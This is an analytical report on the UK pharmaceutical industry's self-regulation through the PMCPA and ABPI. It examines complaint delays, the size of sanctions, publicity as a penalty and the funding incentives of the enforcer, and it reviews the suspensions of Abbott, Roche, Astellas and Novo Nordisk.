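The PMCPA took 11.8 weeks on average to complete a case in 2004 and 38.4 weeks in 2021, according to Boytchev, Mulinari and Ozieranski (2024), in *Delays in dealing with complaints against drug companies are growing, BMJ finds*. The average reached 60.4 weeks for complaints received in 2023 and fell to 52.2 weeks for those received in 2024.

These delays don't show exactly how long the offending promotion continued. A company can withdraw a leaflet as soon as it hears of a complaint, and the PMCPA now gives priority to cases that may affect patient safety. But a company can usually continue the promotion until the Panel rules, and the Panel hasn't suspended material pending an appeal in any case from 2018 onwards.

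Alex Fell, the PMCPA's chief executive, has blamed the delays on the growing number and complexity of complaints. The number of cases did grow, from 73 in 2017 to 130 in 2023. Complexity is a less convincing explanation, if the number of allegations per case is a fair measure of it. The average fell from 5.5 in 2017 to 4.6 in 2023, while the time to complete a case roughly quadrupled. Individual allegations may have become harder to judge, as Mulinari suggested when he linked the complexity of cases to more complex marketing, but he didn't accept that this should delay rulings.

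Staff shortages seem to have mattered more. The PMCPA was short-staffed for 18 months in 2017 and 2018 and again in 2021, and in 2022 it also had to carry out nine company audits. The companies that vote on its charges and levy didn't raise them between 2014 and 2024, a freeze that covered most of the period in which its backlog built up. There is no sign that they meant to slow it down, and they eventually agreed to pay more. But an enforcer that needs its members' votes to raise money can become ineffective even if nobody intends it.

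In December 2023 an ABPI executive wrote that the extra money would help the PMCPA reach its target of considering 90% of cases within 90 days by the end of 2024. Complaints received in 2024 took a year on average, so the PMCPA fell far short of that target.

The PMCPA has since reduced its backlog. It increased the Panel from six members to nine during 2024, started handling similar cases in batches, and issued 161 rulings in 2025, up from 104 the year before. The number of open complaints fell from 155 to 81 during 2025, and to 65 by the end of June 2026 (Fell, 2026, *2025 Annual Report*). By then the PMCPA had completed 77 of the 100 cases from 2025 in an average of 33.8 weeks, almost three times as long as cases took in 2004. The final average will probably be higher because the slowest cases are still open.

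### Do all these breaches prove that the system works?

The ABPI called the first study "simply proof" that self-regulation was working, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies often violate drug advertising codes, study finds*. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) described the number of breaches as "testimony to the efficiency" of systems that identify misconduct. The ABPI added that most of the data came from the PMCPA's own publications, and the MHRA agreed that the research was possible only because the British and Swedish systems were so transparent.

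An enforcer that wanted to protect the industry would be unlikely to publish more than a thousand findings against it. If a country's enforcer reports almost no breaches, it is more likely to be failing to look for them than overseeing only honest companies. Mulinari and colleagues, who are critics of the system, compared data from 30 European self-regulatory bodies and concluded that the British one seemed better than most at identifying potential breaches.

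The industry can use this argument whether breaches rise or fall, by attributing a rise to the PMCPA catching more of them and a fall to companies behaving better. The argument is worth little unless it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

Complaints to the PMCPA nearly doubled after 2017, and they led to findings of a breach about as often as before. If the PMCPA had already been catching most breaches in the mid-2010s, the extra complaints should mostly have been unfounded, because few breaches would have been left to find. Companies may have started to behave much worse at the same time, but the simpler explanation is that many breaches had been going unreported, and probably still are.

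The argument also implies that companies should change their behaviour after being caught. Twenty companies broke the code in at least half of the 18 years, which is evidence against this, even allowing for their size. But companies broke few undertakings, which suggests that being caught does change the specific conduct they promise to stop.

As another measure of its performance, the PMCPA reports that the parties accepted, or the Appeal Board upheld, 98% of the rulings on complaints from 2024. Most of those rulings went unchallenged, however, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to how many would survive an appeal. Companies and complainants appealed against 40, and the Appeal Board overturned 19. Over the complaints from 2021 to 2024, companies won on 66 of the 125 rulings they appealed against, and complainants on 10 of 71. This gap doesn't prove bias, because companies have lawyers and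 can pick their strongest points, whereas many complainants are individuals acting alone.

So the record supports a narrower claim than the ABPI's. The PMCPA is willing to rule against the companies that fund it, often and in public. The complaint statistics can't show whether it catches most of what they do wrong.

A random sample could show how much promotional material breaks the code. The PMCPA already has the power to call in such material. If it checked 400 randomly chosen items each year and published the share in breach, that figure would usually be within five percentage points of the true rate. It would miss what sales representatives say in private, but it wouldn't depend on who happened to complain.

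## What a breach costs a company

A drug company that loses a typical case before the PMCPA pays about £17,500. For complaints received in 2024 the PMCPA found 241 matters in breach across 69 cases, or about 3.5 per case, and it charges an ABPI member that accepts the ruling £5,000 for each. The PMCPA's rates for 2025 were:

| What the company pays for | ABPI member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Each matter in breach, if it accepts the ruling | £5,000 | £6,000 |
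| Each matter in breach, if it appeals and loses | £13,000 | £14,000 |
| Advertising a Clause 2 breach, public reprimand or corrective statement | £4,000 | £4,000 |

Non-members pay more because they don't pay the annual levy. A company that brings an unsuccessful complaint against a rival also has to pay.

The accounts give a similar average. In 2025 the PMCPA collected £1.643 million in administrative charges and decided 161 cases. If companies lost 58% of those cases, as they did for complaints received in 2024, the charges averaged about £17,600 per lost case. Some companies lose several cases a year. The 2024 complaints led to breach rulings against 31 companies, which would have owed an average of about £39,000 each at the members' basic rate.

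The charges don't depend on how much the company earned from the breach, how much harm the breach could have done, or whether the company has offended before. A member that accepts three matters in breach, including one of Clause 2, pays £19,000, while one that appeals over three minor matters and loses pays £39,000. The difference makes sense as a charge for the PMCPA's time, because appeals take more work, but it is an odd way to penalise misconduct. Other industry bodies set penalties differently. In Sweden, a serious offence cost about three and a half times as much as a simple one when Zetterqvist and colleagues studied the system, and Medicines Australia's *What is a sanction?* (2025) lists a "monetary fine" among the penalties under the Australian industry's code.

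Companies also pay for audits. The PMCPA carried out one in 2025 and received £35,000 in audit fees. A company also has to withdraw the offending material and, according to the PMCPA's *Sanctions* page, report what it did to comply and when it last used the material. Scrapping a national campaign could easily cost more than £17,500, but companies don't publish these costs.

### The charges as a share of sales

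Zetterqvist and colleagues estimated that drug companies in the UK together paid an average of €765,000 a year in charges, audit fees and publicity costs between 2009 and 2012. This was about 0.0051% of the industry's sales of prescription medicines, or €51 for every €1 million. Because the calculation uses sales by the whole industry, the companies that broke the code paid a somewhat larger share of their own sales. The Pharmaceutical Journal incorrectly reported the figure as a share of the sanctioned companies' sales.

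Drug companies in the United States spent an estimated 9% of their sales revenue on promotion in 2010. If companies in the UK spent the same share, the PMCPA's charges added about 57p to every £1,000 they spent on promotion.

Companies paid more in 2025, when charges, audit fees and contributions to advertising came to £1.73 million. The earlier estimate implies annual sales of about €15 billion. If sales hadn't grown since then, the 2025 payments would be a little over 0.01% of sales. Any growth would make that share smaller.

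In Becker's model, deterrence depends on the extra profit from the breach, not the company's total sales, so these percentages aren't a good measure of it. The charge also looks small compared with that profit. In the earlier invented example, the leaflet brought in an extra £50,000 of profit a month, so a £17,500 charge would cancel about eleven days of it. For companies to lose money by breaking the code, most of the loss would usually have to come from something other than the charge.

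### How often companies face heavier sanctions

Complaints received between 2022 and 2024 led to 233 cases in breach, of which 46 involved Clause 2. The Appeal Board imposed additional sanctions in three cases and reported no company to the ABPI Board. At least 43 of the 46 Clause 2 cases therefore ended with only the charge, the undertaking and publicity.

The table compares these cases with those Zetterqvist and colleagues counted for 2004 to 2012. For the earlier period, the figures for additional sanctions are the number of rulings that led to each sanction, so an audit that followed several rulings may be counted more than once.

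| | 2004–2012 | Complaints from 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in breach | 597 | 233 |
| Cases involving Clause 2 | 92 | 46 |
| Audits | 20 | 2 |
| Public reprimands | 11 | 2 |
| Corrective statements | 2 | 0 |
| Suspensions from the ABPI | 3 | 0 |

Clause 2 cases rose from about ten a year in the earlier period to about 15, while audits and reprimands became rarer. The Appeal Board seems to use its stronger powers in bursts, and these figures don't show that it has steadily become more lenient. The recent figures go by the date of the complaint, so they leave out Novo Nordisk's suspension in 2023 and the nine audits that the PMCPA carried out in 2022, all of which arose from earlier complaints.

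Clause 2 has not stopped companies from committing further serious breaches. Of the 81 companies that broke it between 2004 and 2021, around half did so in at least two different years, and 16 did so in four to nine different years, according to Fierce Pharma's *‘Persistent and severe misconduct’ triggers call for reform*. Responsive regulation requires penalties to escalate, so those 16 companies should have faced a tougher one each time. But from 2004 to 2012, only 19 of the 102 rulings under Clause 2 led to any additional sanction. The Appeal Board may have saved these sanctions for the worst repeat offenders, but the totals don't show whether it did.

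### Are the sanctions too lenient?

Mulinari told The Pharmaceutical Journal in 2024 that there are "no true financial penalties for breaching companies". He and his colleagues object to the size of the charges and to their purpose, which is to fund the complaints system, not to compensate anyone for harm or take away the profit from illegal or misleading promotion. Piotr Ozieranski, a University of Bath researcher who co-wrote the later study of the complaint statistics, wants government regulators to be able to impose substantial financial penalties for serious or repeated offences. Peter Mansfield, who founded the campaign group Healthy Skepticism, argued in The Pharmaceutical Journal's 2015 report that companies will keep overpromoting their drugs as long as doing so is profitable.

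The industry can point out that the PMCPA has never presented the charges as fines, and Zetterqvist and colleagues accept that they reflect the cost of running the system. Boytchev and colleagues reported that the ABPI raised the basic charge from £3,500 to £5,000 in January 2024 to help pay for faster rulings. So nobody in the industry seems to be arguing that £17,500 is enough to deter a large drug company, but that leaves open what is supposed to deter companies instead.

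The PMCPA (2014) called publicity "the main sanction" in an advertisement naming companies that had breached Clause 2. Heather Simmonds, then its director, told the BMJ that publishing the outcome of a case "does really hurt" and can affect a company's share price, its dealings with other organisations and its reputation with doctors (Mooney, 2010). She also thought the PMCPA's detailed case reports were more effective than the brief information available in other countries.

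Simmonds was responding to a repeat breach by Procter & Gamble. In October 2009 the PMCPA ruled against the company for using the slogan "Confidence in colitis", and the company had to withdraw its material at its own expense. Six months later the PMCPA had to act against it again over the same slogan. Simmonds blamed human error and pointed out that the company had reported the second breach itself. That is some evidence that the company took the code seriously, but the first ruling hadn't made it careful enough. A large fine might have persuaded it to check more thoroughly that the old material was gone, but might also have made it less willing to report a breach.

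Defenders of the system can also argue that a case disrupts the company. Staff have to collect documents and answer the allegations, a senior manager has to sign the undertaking, and the Appeal Board can call in a senior representative to report on progress. This may matter more to the people involved than a charge the company can easily afford. *The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), an interview study by Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, gives this argument some support because it found that bad publicity troubled executives even when it did little financial damage.

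There is very little evidence that breaches damage careers. In February 2023 Novo Nordisk's UK general manager stepped down as president of a national drug industry group amid the scandal that led to the company's suspension, according to the trade press report *Novo Nordisk hit with two-year suspension from UK pharma group* (2023). One resignation during one of the industry's biggest British marketing scandals is weak evidence of what happens to a manager who approves an ordinary misleading leaflet. Bonuses and promotions may well depend on avoiding breaches, but if so, companies do not disclose this.

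A better argument for low charges is that they keep most cases simple. Companies accept the great majority of rulings against them, but they might hire lawyers and fight more of them if each case cost £500,000. Companies appealed in six cases from complaints received in 2022, nine from 2023 and 13 from 2024. The higher charges may have contributed to this rise, although the numbers are small and companies may have had better grounds for appeal. The industry could reduce this problem by keeping the ordinary charge low and adding a large penalty only for repeated or serious breaches. Ozieranski proposes something similar, but he would give the government the power to impose the penalty.

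### Does bad publicity cost drug companies money?

Nobody appears to have tested whether PMCPA rulings affect prescribing, sales or share prices. That is a serious gap in the case for a system whose main sanction is publicity. The best available evidence comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes letters to companies whose drug promotion it considers misleading.

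Tipton, Bharadwaj and Robertson (2009), in *Regulatory Exposure of Deceptive Marketing and Its Impact on Firm Value*, used an event study to measure how investors reacted to these letters. The method compares a company's share return around an event with the return normally expected, and attributes the difference to the event. After the FDA exposed deceptive marketing, companies lost about 1% of their market value, or $86 million for the median-sized company in the sample. The letters imposed no fine and did not order companies to pay for corrective advertising, so investors must have expected other costs, such as lost prescriptions and lawsuits. *Stock Market Response to Regulatory Reports of Deceptive Advertising*, another event study of the drug industry, found a similar average fall of 0.91%.

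If a PMCPA ruling had even a hundredth of the effect that Tipton and colleagues measured, it would cost a company of that size $860,000, far more than the administrative charge. So Simmonds's claim is plausible, and critics who look only at the charges may miss most of the penalty.

However, the reaction is likely to be much weaker in Britain. The FDA is a state regulator, and major American newspapers often report its letters, which may alert investors to expensive American lawsuits. A PMCPA ruling usually concerns a multinational's marketing in one country, which may account for only a small part of its revenue. Tipton and colleagues found that shares fell when companies aimed misleading promotion at consumers or made highly egregious claims about a drug's effectiveness, but found no significant fall for unsupported claims that a drug was better than its rivals. In Britain, companies can't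 normally advertise prescription medicines to the public, and many cases concern claims and comparisons made to doctors.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) found that companies penalised by UK financial regulators suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the size of their fines. But they suffered these losses only when they had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. It's hard to say which group patients resemble, because they take the medicine but a doctor usually chooses it and the NHS pays. Doctors who feel deceived can prescribe something else, much as a bank's customers can leave. But if doctors never hear about the ruling, or don't care, the company may lose very little business even when the promotion put patients at risk.

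The Royal College of Physicians and the Royal College of General Practitioners responded to Novo Nordisk's suspension by ending their partnerships with the company and returning outstanding grants, according to the University of Bath. Losing the cooperation of two leading medical bodies is a real loss for a company that sells to doctors. But Margaret McCartney, a lecturer at the University of St Andrews School of Medicine, told Boytchev and colleagues that the NHS still let the company fund obesity clinics despite the damage to its reputation. She also called the PMCPA's charges "nothing to massive companies".

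In their BMJ analysis of the suspension, Mulinari and Ozieranski put part of the blame on the medical profession. They concluded that the vast majority of health professionals and organisations exposed to unethical marketing by Novo Nordisk, and by Astellas before it, had tacitly accepted it. They want NHS bodies, universities and medical societies to review their ties with any company that breaks the code and to publish their reasons for keeping or ending them. This would make publicity a stronger sanction without changing the PMCPA's powers. They also concede part of the industry's argument, since their proposal depends on companies responding when their customers care.

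### An enforcer that earns money from breaches

The PMCPA's income from charges grew from £874,000 in 2023 to £1.643 million in 2025, because it raised its rates and completed more cases. Over the same period it went from a deficit of about £409,000 to a surplus of £187,000. Charges made up 54% of its income in 2025, so companies might reasonably ask whether it has an incentive to rule against them.

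There is little sign that the PMCPA finds breaches to raise money. The breach rate fell from 65% for complaints received in 2023 to 58% for 2024, even though the PMCPA was charging more for each breach by the time it decided most of the 2024 cases. When one company complains about another, the loser pays, so the PMCPA can collect a charge whether or not it finds a breach. Companies overturned about half of the rulings they appealed from the 2024 complaints, but they chose which ones to challenge, so that rate may not hold for rulings in general.

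The PMCPA's funding protects it from pressure by any single company. The largest ABPI members pay a levy of up to £48,000 a year, less than 2% of the PMCPA's income, so it could afford to lose one of them.

The PMCPA would have more trouble covering its costs if breaches fell across the whole industry. In 2025 it called up £5,650 of a maximum levy of £6,000 per vote, so it could raise only about £76,000 more without asking ABPI members for a higher limit. Together with its surplus, that would have covered a fall of about 16% in income from charges. A larger fall would have forced it to cut costs, draw on its reserves of £589,000 or ask members for more money. Fewer breaches would eventually mean less work, but staff account for 68% of its spending, and it couldn't lay off trained adjudicators whenever complaints fell and rehire them when complaints rose.

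The funding rules also discourage the PMCPA from looking for breaches itself. Companies pay no charge for breaches they accept after active monitoring, so a serious monitoring programme would take staff time and bring in little or no money. Staff shortages could explain the lack of monitoring just as well, but even a fully staffed PMCPA would need a larger levy or another source of income to do much of it.

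## Four companies that were suspended: Abbott, Roche, Astellas and Novo Nordisk

When the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk in March 2023, it said this was its eighth suspension in 40 years, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*. Abbott, Roche and Astellas were among the companies suspended earlier. Suspensions are too rare to show much about ordinary breaches. But the PMCPA's reports on these cases quote internal documents and the companies' defences, so they show much more than the complaint statistics do about what managers knew and how honestly they answered questions.

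### Abbott: greyhounds, a lap-dancing club and Wimbledon

In January 2004 sales representatives from Abbott Laboratories, an American drug company, took 27 doctors to a greyhound track in Manchester, according to CorpWatch's *UK: Drug firm censured for lapdancing junket*. The Code allowed hospitality only if it was secondary to the purpose of a meeting, and Abbott kept no record of who came or what the meeting was about. PR Watch's *Drug Company Reps Take Doctors To The Dogs, Lap-Dancing & Tennis* reported that a senior manager also took a health professional to a lap-dancing club, and that a senior manager gave hospital consultants Centre Court tickets for Wimbledon.

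An anonymous whistleblower complained in mid-2005. Abbott said it already knew about the problem and had investigated it. It also said the employees involved had resigned or lost their jobs before the PMCPA's investigation began in July (MM+M, *Abbott scolded by British pharma trade group over sales rep ethics*). If so, Abbott had dealt with the staff, but the case still began only because a whistleblower complained.

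The PMCPA audited Abbott in November 2005, and the ABPI suspended it for at least six months from 1 January 2006. According to the PMCPA (2006), the ABPI Board considered the case one of the most serious it had dealt with, but accepted that Abbott's current managers were trying to prevent a repeat. Abbott still had to follow the Code while suspended.

The PMCPA soon opened another case against Abbott, after The Sun reported in February 2006 that its representatives had been to a Glasgow club with a hospital consultant during a medical conference. The Panel found a breach of Clause 2, based partly on a £40.90 drinks bill. Abbott appealed and won after producing a statement from the consultant that the company had not paid for any hospitality. According to the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/1799/2/06*, Abbott also complained that it was oppressive to pursue a company that was already suspended, since the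 only practical effect would be more bad publicity. That a large company fought so hard over £40.90 is some evidence for the PMCPA's view that publicity hurts. But Abbott was also right that the ABPI had few other penalties left to threaten it with.

### Roche: a slimming clinic and a bogus pharmacist

In the early 2000s, the Swiss company Roche sold its prescription weight-loss drug Xenical to a group of private slimming clinics. Roche checked the registration of the doctor named on the account form but not that of the clinics' owner, who falsely claimed to be a pharmacist. According to the PMCPA's case report (2008), some Roche staff had worried since 2000 that supplying such clinics was illegal, but the company's legal department disagreed.

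By 2003 the clinics were ordering so much Xenical that Roche suspected them of reselling it. In May Roche sent an employee to pose as a patient. The owner saw him alone and sold him a pack for £75. Roche knew the owner wasn't a doctor, but the employee reported that a lay person would have taken him for one. Roche limited the clinics' orders but kept supplying them until 2005. The Appeal Board later concluded that the visit should have made Roche strongly suspect a risk to patients, but that Roche had acted mainly on its commercial worry about resale.

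In August 2004 Roche agreed to give the owner £55,000 towards buying another clinic. The former employee who later complained to the PMCPA quoted an internal estimate that the deal would bring in £15,000 a month from sales of 500 packs, so Roche would recover its money within four months. The estimate is of sales, not profits, but it is a rare written record of what a company expected to gain from a breach. At 2025 rates, the typical £17,500 charge for losing a case would equal about five weeks of those sales.

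Roche paid £20,000 and cancelled the other £35,000 when the MHRA contacted it in March 2005. According to the complainant, the MHRA had heard about the owner from a neurologist treating a clinic patient who had had an epileptic fit. The complainant learned of the affair from colleagues and told her manager in Switzerland the same day. Roche dismissed her eight working days later. An employment tribunal found the dismissal unfair. Roche said the tribunal had rejected her claim that she was dismissed for whistleblowing, and she was appealing on that point. She complained to the PMCPA in February 2008, a week after the Financial Times published an article about the clinics. The PMCPA treated the article as a separate complaint.

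Roche told the PMCPA that it was the victim of a crime. That was partly true, since two men had pleaded guilty to medicines offences in November 2007. Roche also said that the MHRA had cleared it of wrongdoing, and that the £55,000 was meant to help local patients and had nothing to do with prescribing. However, the internal funding proposal covered only how much more Xenical the new clinic would use. On appeal, Roche argued instead that selling a medicine isn't promotion, so the PMCPA had no power to judge the supply. The Appeal Board upheld the rulings against Roche.

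The ABPI suspended Roche for at least six months from 14 July 2008 and made its return depend on a satisfactory audit. The PMCPA had already audited Roche three times over an unrelated case from 2006. Those audits came after the clinic payments, so they aren't evidence that audits fail to prevent misconduct.

In February 2009 the ABPI Board decided to reinstate Roche, but Roche declined to rejoin. Its spokeswoman, Susie Hackett, said that summer that the company had told the ABPI this months earlier, and that the decision had nothing to do with the Code, which Roche would continue to follow (O'Brien, 2009, *Roche's ABPI exit*). The ABPI lost a six-figure annual subscription, and the PMCPA could no longer threaten Roche with suspension. The ABPI responded that every other sanction still applied, and for a while it disputed that Roche had left.

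Roche kept its promise to stay within the system. In November 2009 an anonymous complainant alleged that it was paying a chain of chemists £100,000 a year to get Xenical to patients. The PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/2276/11/09* (2010) records that Roche answered the complaint and that the Panel found no breach. Roche rejoined the ABPI in September 2016, according to PharmaTimes' *Roche rejoins APBI* (2016).

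Roche voluntarily spent seven years outside the ABPI, so it can't be very afraid of a six-month suspension. But it chose to stay under the Code when it could have left and dealt directly with the MHRA. It may have preferred the PMCPA to the state, or thought that a drug company without a code would look bad to the NHS. Either way, Roche's acceptance of the Code didn't depend on ABPI membership. That is good for the system's coverage, but it also means that the ABPI's most severe sanctions take away membership, which a big company can do without.

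### Astellas: a meeting in Milan and false answers about it

In February 2014 the European arm of the Japanese company Astellas invited more than 100 cancer specialists and urologists to Milan for what it called an advisory board, and paid most of them €1,000 each. According to *The whistleblowing drama behind Astellas's suspension from the ABPI* (Cohen, Mulinari and Ozieranski, 2019), the event's real purpose was to promote the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide for a use that regulators hadn't approved and to test marketing claims on the doctors.

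A doctor who had been there complained in January 2015. Astellas told the PMCPA that it had chosen its guests for their clinical expertise. The PMCPA nonetheless found a breach of Clause 2, and Astellas had to send a corrective statement to the five guests from the UK. One week later, someone who appeared to be an Astellas employee complained that the company had lied in its answer, and supplied the briefing it had sent to its national branches. In the briefing, Astellas asked for opinion leaders who might become "local product champions". In one email, UK staff proposed a doctor known for prescribing a rival drug, in the hope of winning him over.

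Astellas admitted that its answer had been incomplete but denied any intention to mislead. In December 2015 the PMCPA audited the European company and its UK sister company. Staff of the European company also lied to the auditors in individual interviews. After the auditors spoke to the group's global chief executive, the Japanese parent hired outside lawyers to investigate. The lawyers found that everyone who helped write the original answer had known about the real selection criteria. The Appeal Board called this "deception on a grand scale" and one of the worst cases it had ever considered, according to the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/2780/7/15*.

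The PMCPA therefore needed two complaints, an audit and a private investigation to find out how Astellas had picked five British guests. The auditors deserve credit for going to the superiors of the people who were deceiving them. But they knew where to look only because an employee had given them the briefing, and a more careful company might never have put the criteria in writing.

The ABPI suspended Astellas UK for 12 months from 24 June 2016. Over the following winter the company reported that it had also not properly trained or supervised agency nurses who worked with patients, and that promotional material for eight drugs had left out required information about side effects and precautions. In June 2017 the ABPI Board seriously considered expelling Astellas, but instead extended the suspension to two years, the longest its rules allowed. The Board warned that it would reconsider expulsion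 if the next audits didn't show significant progress.

Astellas returned to full membership in June 2018, but another ruling against it soon followed, this time over a 2010 hospital payment that Astellas had linked to the use of its transplant drug. The company had again given the PMCPA incomplete and misleading information. Heather Simmonds, then the PMCPA's director, told Cohen and colleagues that the PMCPA had recommended expelling Astellas for at least five years. The ABPI Board refused because it thought the earlier suspension was enough and the company was improving.

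The Board had a reasonable case for not expelling Astellas over the payment, which was eight years old, and Astellas had changed its senior managers since then. But the misleading answers were recent, and it is hard to think what would justify expulsion if giving them while already under audit for misleading the PMCPA did not. The 2024 rules would make a refusal to expel much harder to justify.

### Novo Nordisk: a training course for up to 13,000 people

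Early in 2020 a British company that trained health professionals asked Novo Nordisk, which made the prescription weight-loss drug Saxenda, to sponsor its course on weight management. Novo Nordisk agreed to pay for up to 13,000 people to take the course between February 2020 and December 2021, and said the price was £13.70 each. The contract allowed for up to £350,500, about twice what 13,000 places would cost at that price.

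Novo Nordisk also agreed to pay for a patient group direction for anyone who finished the course and wanted one. This is a written instruction that allows health professionals such as pharmacists to supply a prescription drug to patients who meet certain criteria, without individual prescriptions. The direction covered only Saxenda and normally cost £79. By July 2021, 4,399 people had completed the course and 599 had activated a direction. At the normal price, those 599 directions would have cost about £47,000 in total.

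The course taught them how to set up a private weight-loss service, mostly around Saxenda. According to the PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*, a module of 21 slides focused on the drug and how to use it, while only two slides in the whole webinar covered the alternatives. The speaker's notes described one competitor as "a riskier drug" and listed another's side effects, but the same slide gave none for Saxenda. A later module mentioned that 40% of patients had side effects. It also had a slide headed "Pricing and Potential Profit", and all four of the course's case studies were about whether the patient was suitable for Saxenda. Novo Nordisk's representatives attended the webinars and afterwards contacted consenting participants to offer help setting up a service.

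#### The company's defence

In June 2021 an anonymous complainant, who claimed to be a health professional, sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post advertising the course. The post didn't mention Novo Nordisk, although the page it linked to did. The complainant had no copy of the training materials and asked the PMCPA to get them.

Novo Nordisk "categorically refuted" every allegation. It asked what the PMCPA had done to check the complainant's identity. It said it believed the complaint was malicious and had arisen from two recent employment tribunal cases, and it suspected that one of the people behind the complaint was working with a rival drug company. It also called the complaint grossly defamatory and "actionable", meaning the company could sue.

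Novo Nordisk's arguments about the course itself were better. The trainer had started teaching weight management in 2019, before Novo Nordisk was involved, and had written the materials. Novo Nordisk said it had checked them only for accuracy. It had legal advice that paying for the directions was acceptable. It was worried about clinics that offered weight-loss treatment without proper training, and had reported some of them to the MHRA. Only about one participant in seven had used the directions, so they would not have been very effective as a bribe.

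The Panel and the Appeal Board rejected this defence. A company can sponsor independent training without being responsible for its content, but only if it really stays at arm's length, and Novo Nordisk's contract let its representatives attend the meetings and follow up with participants. The low take-up is some evidence of how well the offer worked, but not of why Novo Nordisk made it. The written agreement had provided for a direction for each of the 13,000 participants.

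The most damaging evidence was Novo Nordisk's admission, at the appeal hearing in September 2022, that it could not have approved the webinar under the Code if it had made the webinar itself. The Appeal Board concluded that the company appeared to have knowingly paid someone else to do what it wasn't allowed to do. The Board publicly reprimanded Novo Nordisk, partly because of the possible effect on patient safety, and reported the company to the ABPI Board.

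#### From the ruling to the suspension

Novo Nordisk signed its first undertaking on 22 June 2022, exactly a year after the complaint and almost six months after the sponsorship agreement was due to end. By then, even a company that wanted to obey the ruling immediately would have had little left to stop.

The ABPI Board first considered the case in October 2022. Most of those present wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk immediately, but they fell short of the 75% majority that the ABPI's rules required. The Board asked for an audit instead, to find out whether the course was a one-off. The auditors visited in December, and their report didn't reassure the Board. The company seemed to be putting the necessary compliance systems in place only after it had been audited. In March 2023 the Board voted unanimously to suspend the company for two years, with two more audits, regular progress reports and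 checks on its promotional material before use.

In April 2024, a year into the suspension, the Board acknowledged some progress but questioned Novo Nordisk's culture, how quickly it was acting, and whether its global leadership had taken the case seriously enough. The next audit, in October 2024, went much better. On 11 March 2025 the Board voted unanimously to readmit the company, with no conditions or extra monitoring.

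Richard Torbett, the ABPI's chief executive, said it was right that Novo Nordisk's "peers held them accountable". Sebnem Avsar Tuna, who ran Novo Nordisk in the UK, said the company had taken the suspension extremely seriously "from day one" (ABPI (2025)). Avsar Tuna's statement is hard to reconcile with the doubts the ABPI Board had expressed 11 months earlier.

In a separate case, AUTH/3876/2/24, the PMCPA ruled that Novo Nordisk had failed to disclose, or to disclose accurately, payments to healthcare and patient organisations between 2015 and 2022. This was another breach of Clause 2. All of the payments came before the suspension, so the ruling doesn't prove that the reforms failed. In October 2022 the ABPI Board had asked whether the training course was a one-off. The ruling shows that it wasn't, because for eight years the company had also been breaking the rules that let outsiders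 see whom it was paying.

### How long it took to catch them

None of these cases began with the PMCPA looking for breaches, and no rival company openly complained. Abbott's case began with an anonymous whistleblower, and Roche's with a dismissed employee and a newspaper. A doctor reported Astellas's Milan meeting, but an employee exposed the lies about it. Novo Nordisk's complainant may have been an outsider who happened to see a LinkedIn post or, as the company suspected, a former employee.

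The doctors and pharmacists who received these benefits were much less help. As far as Cohen and colleagues could tell, only one of about 100 guests in Milan complained to a regulator. People who accept a free trip or course have little reason to report it, and some may not realise anything is wrong.

Relying on insiders is risky because they have a lot to lose. Cohen and colleagues interviewed a former Astellas employee who had warned a senior director in writing that the company might deceive the PMCPA. The employee claimed that Astellas then excluded them from meetings and sent them home. Astellas didn't respond directly to that claim, and the two sides reached a financial settlement.

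The table shows how long each case took. For Roche, the period starts with the undercover visit in May 2003, because the Appeal Board thought the company should have become suspicious then.

| Company | Conduct | Complaint | Suspension | Conduct to suspension | Complaint to suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | January 2004 | July 2005 | January 2006 | 2 years | 6 months |
| Roche | May 2003 | February 2008 | July 2008 | 5 years 2 months | 5 months |
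| Astellas | February 2014 | January 2015 | June 2016 | 2 years 4 months | 17 months |
| Novo Nordisk | February 2020 | June 2021 | March 2023 | 3 years 1 month | 21 months |

In the two older cases, Abbott and Roche, most of the delay came before anyone complained. With Astellas and Novo Nordisk, the system took longer to deal with the complaints than the complainants had taken to make them. Astellas's lies caused much of the delay in its case, but Novo Nordisk's case depended largely on a contract and a set of slides that the company had handed over at the start.

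Roche's case might not be heard today. The company stopped supplying the clinics in 2005, almost three years before the complaint, so the case would fall outside the PMCPA's new two-year limit. The PMCPA might well make an exception because a bogus pharmacist had obtained a prescription drug, but a dismissed employee still fighting a tribunal case couldn't be sure of that.

### What suspension takes away

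A suspended company loses its say in the ABPI's policy work and its place in working groups, networking events and training. While Astellas was suspended, it also lost its role in the Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme, an arrangement on drug prices between the government and the ABPI. That loss could matter to a company that sells a lot to the NHS. A suspended company can still sell and promote all its medicines, and it must still follow the Code.

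Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the scandal had reduced Astellas's sales or profits. NICE, which decides which treatments the NHS should offer in England, recommended enzalutamide in January 2016, the same month the PMCPA made the false answers public. Astellas's share price rose steadily in the weeks after the suspension. This wasn't an event study, and Britain is only one of Astellas's markets, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed, though probably not a large one.

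Audits are more of a burden. In 2019 each cost between £15,000 and £20,000, and the PMCPA audited each of the two Astellas companies six times between December 2015 and April 2019. If they paid the usual fee each time, the 12 audits cost between £180,000 and £240,000 in total, not counting staff time spent preparing for the audits and carrying out the recommendations. That is more than ten times the typical charge for losing a case today, but still a small sum for a multinational.

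Novo Nordisk's heaviest loss may have been its partnerships with the two royal colleges. The colleges, rather than the ABPI, ended those partnerships.

### Did suspension reform these companies?

The ABPI can make a good case that suspension led to reform, at least at Astellas and Novo Nordisk. Both companies set up new compliance systems, and Astellas also replaced its senior managers in the UK and Europe. The audits were also strict. After the fourth audit of Astellas, in October 2017, the Appeal Board said that the company would have fallen well short of the standard for readmission if its suspension had ended then. If the ABPI had only wanted to end the embarrassment, it could have readmitted Astellas after the first year.

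The timing is also evidence that threats work. Astellas made slow progress after its first audit and suspension. The Appeal Board said real momentum began in the summer of 2017, just after the ABPI Board had doubled the suspension and threatened expulsion. Novo Nordisk likewise satisfied the Board only after being rebuked in April 2024. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of escalating penalties would predict this pattern. However, the ABPI credited much of the change at Astellas to the general manager of its UK company, who was new in 2017, so the improvement might have happened without the threat.

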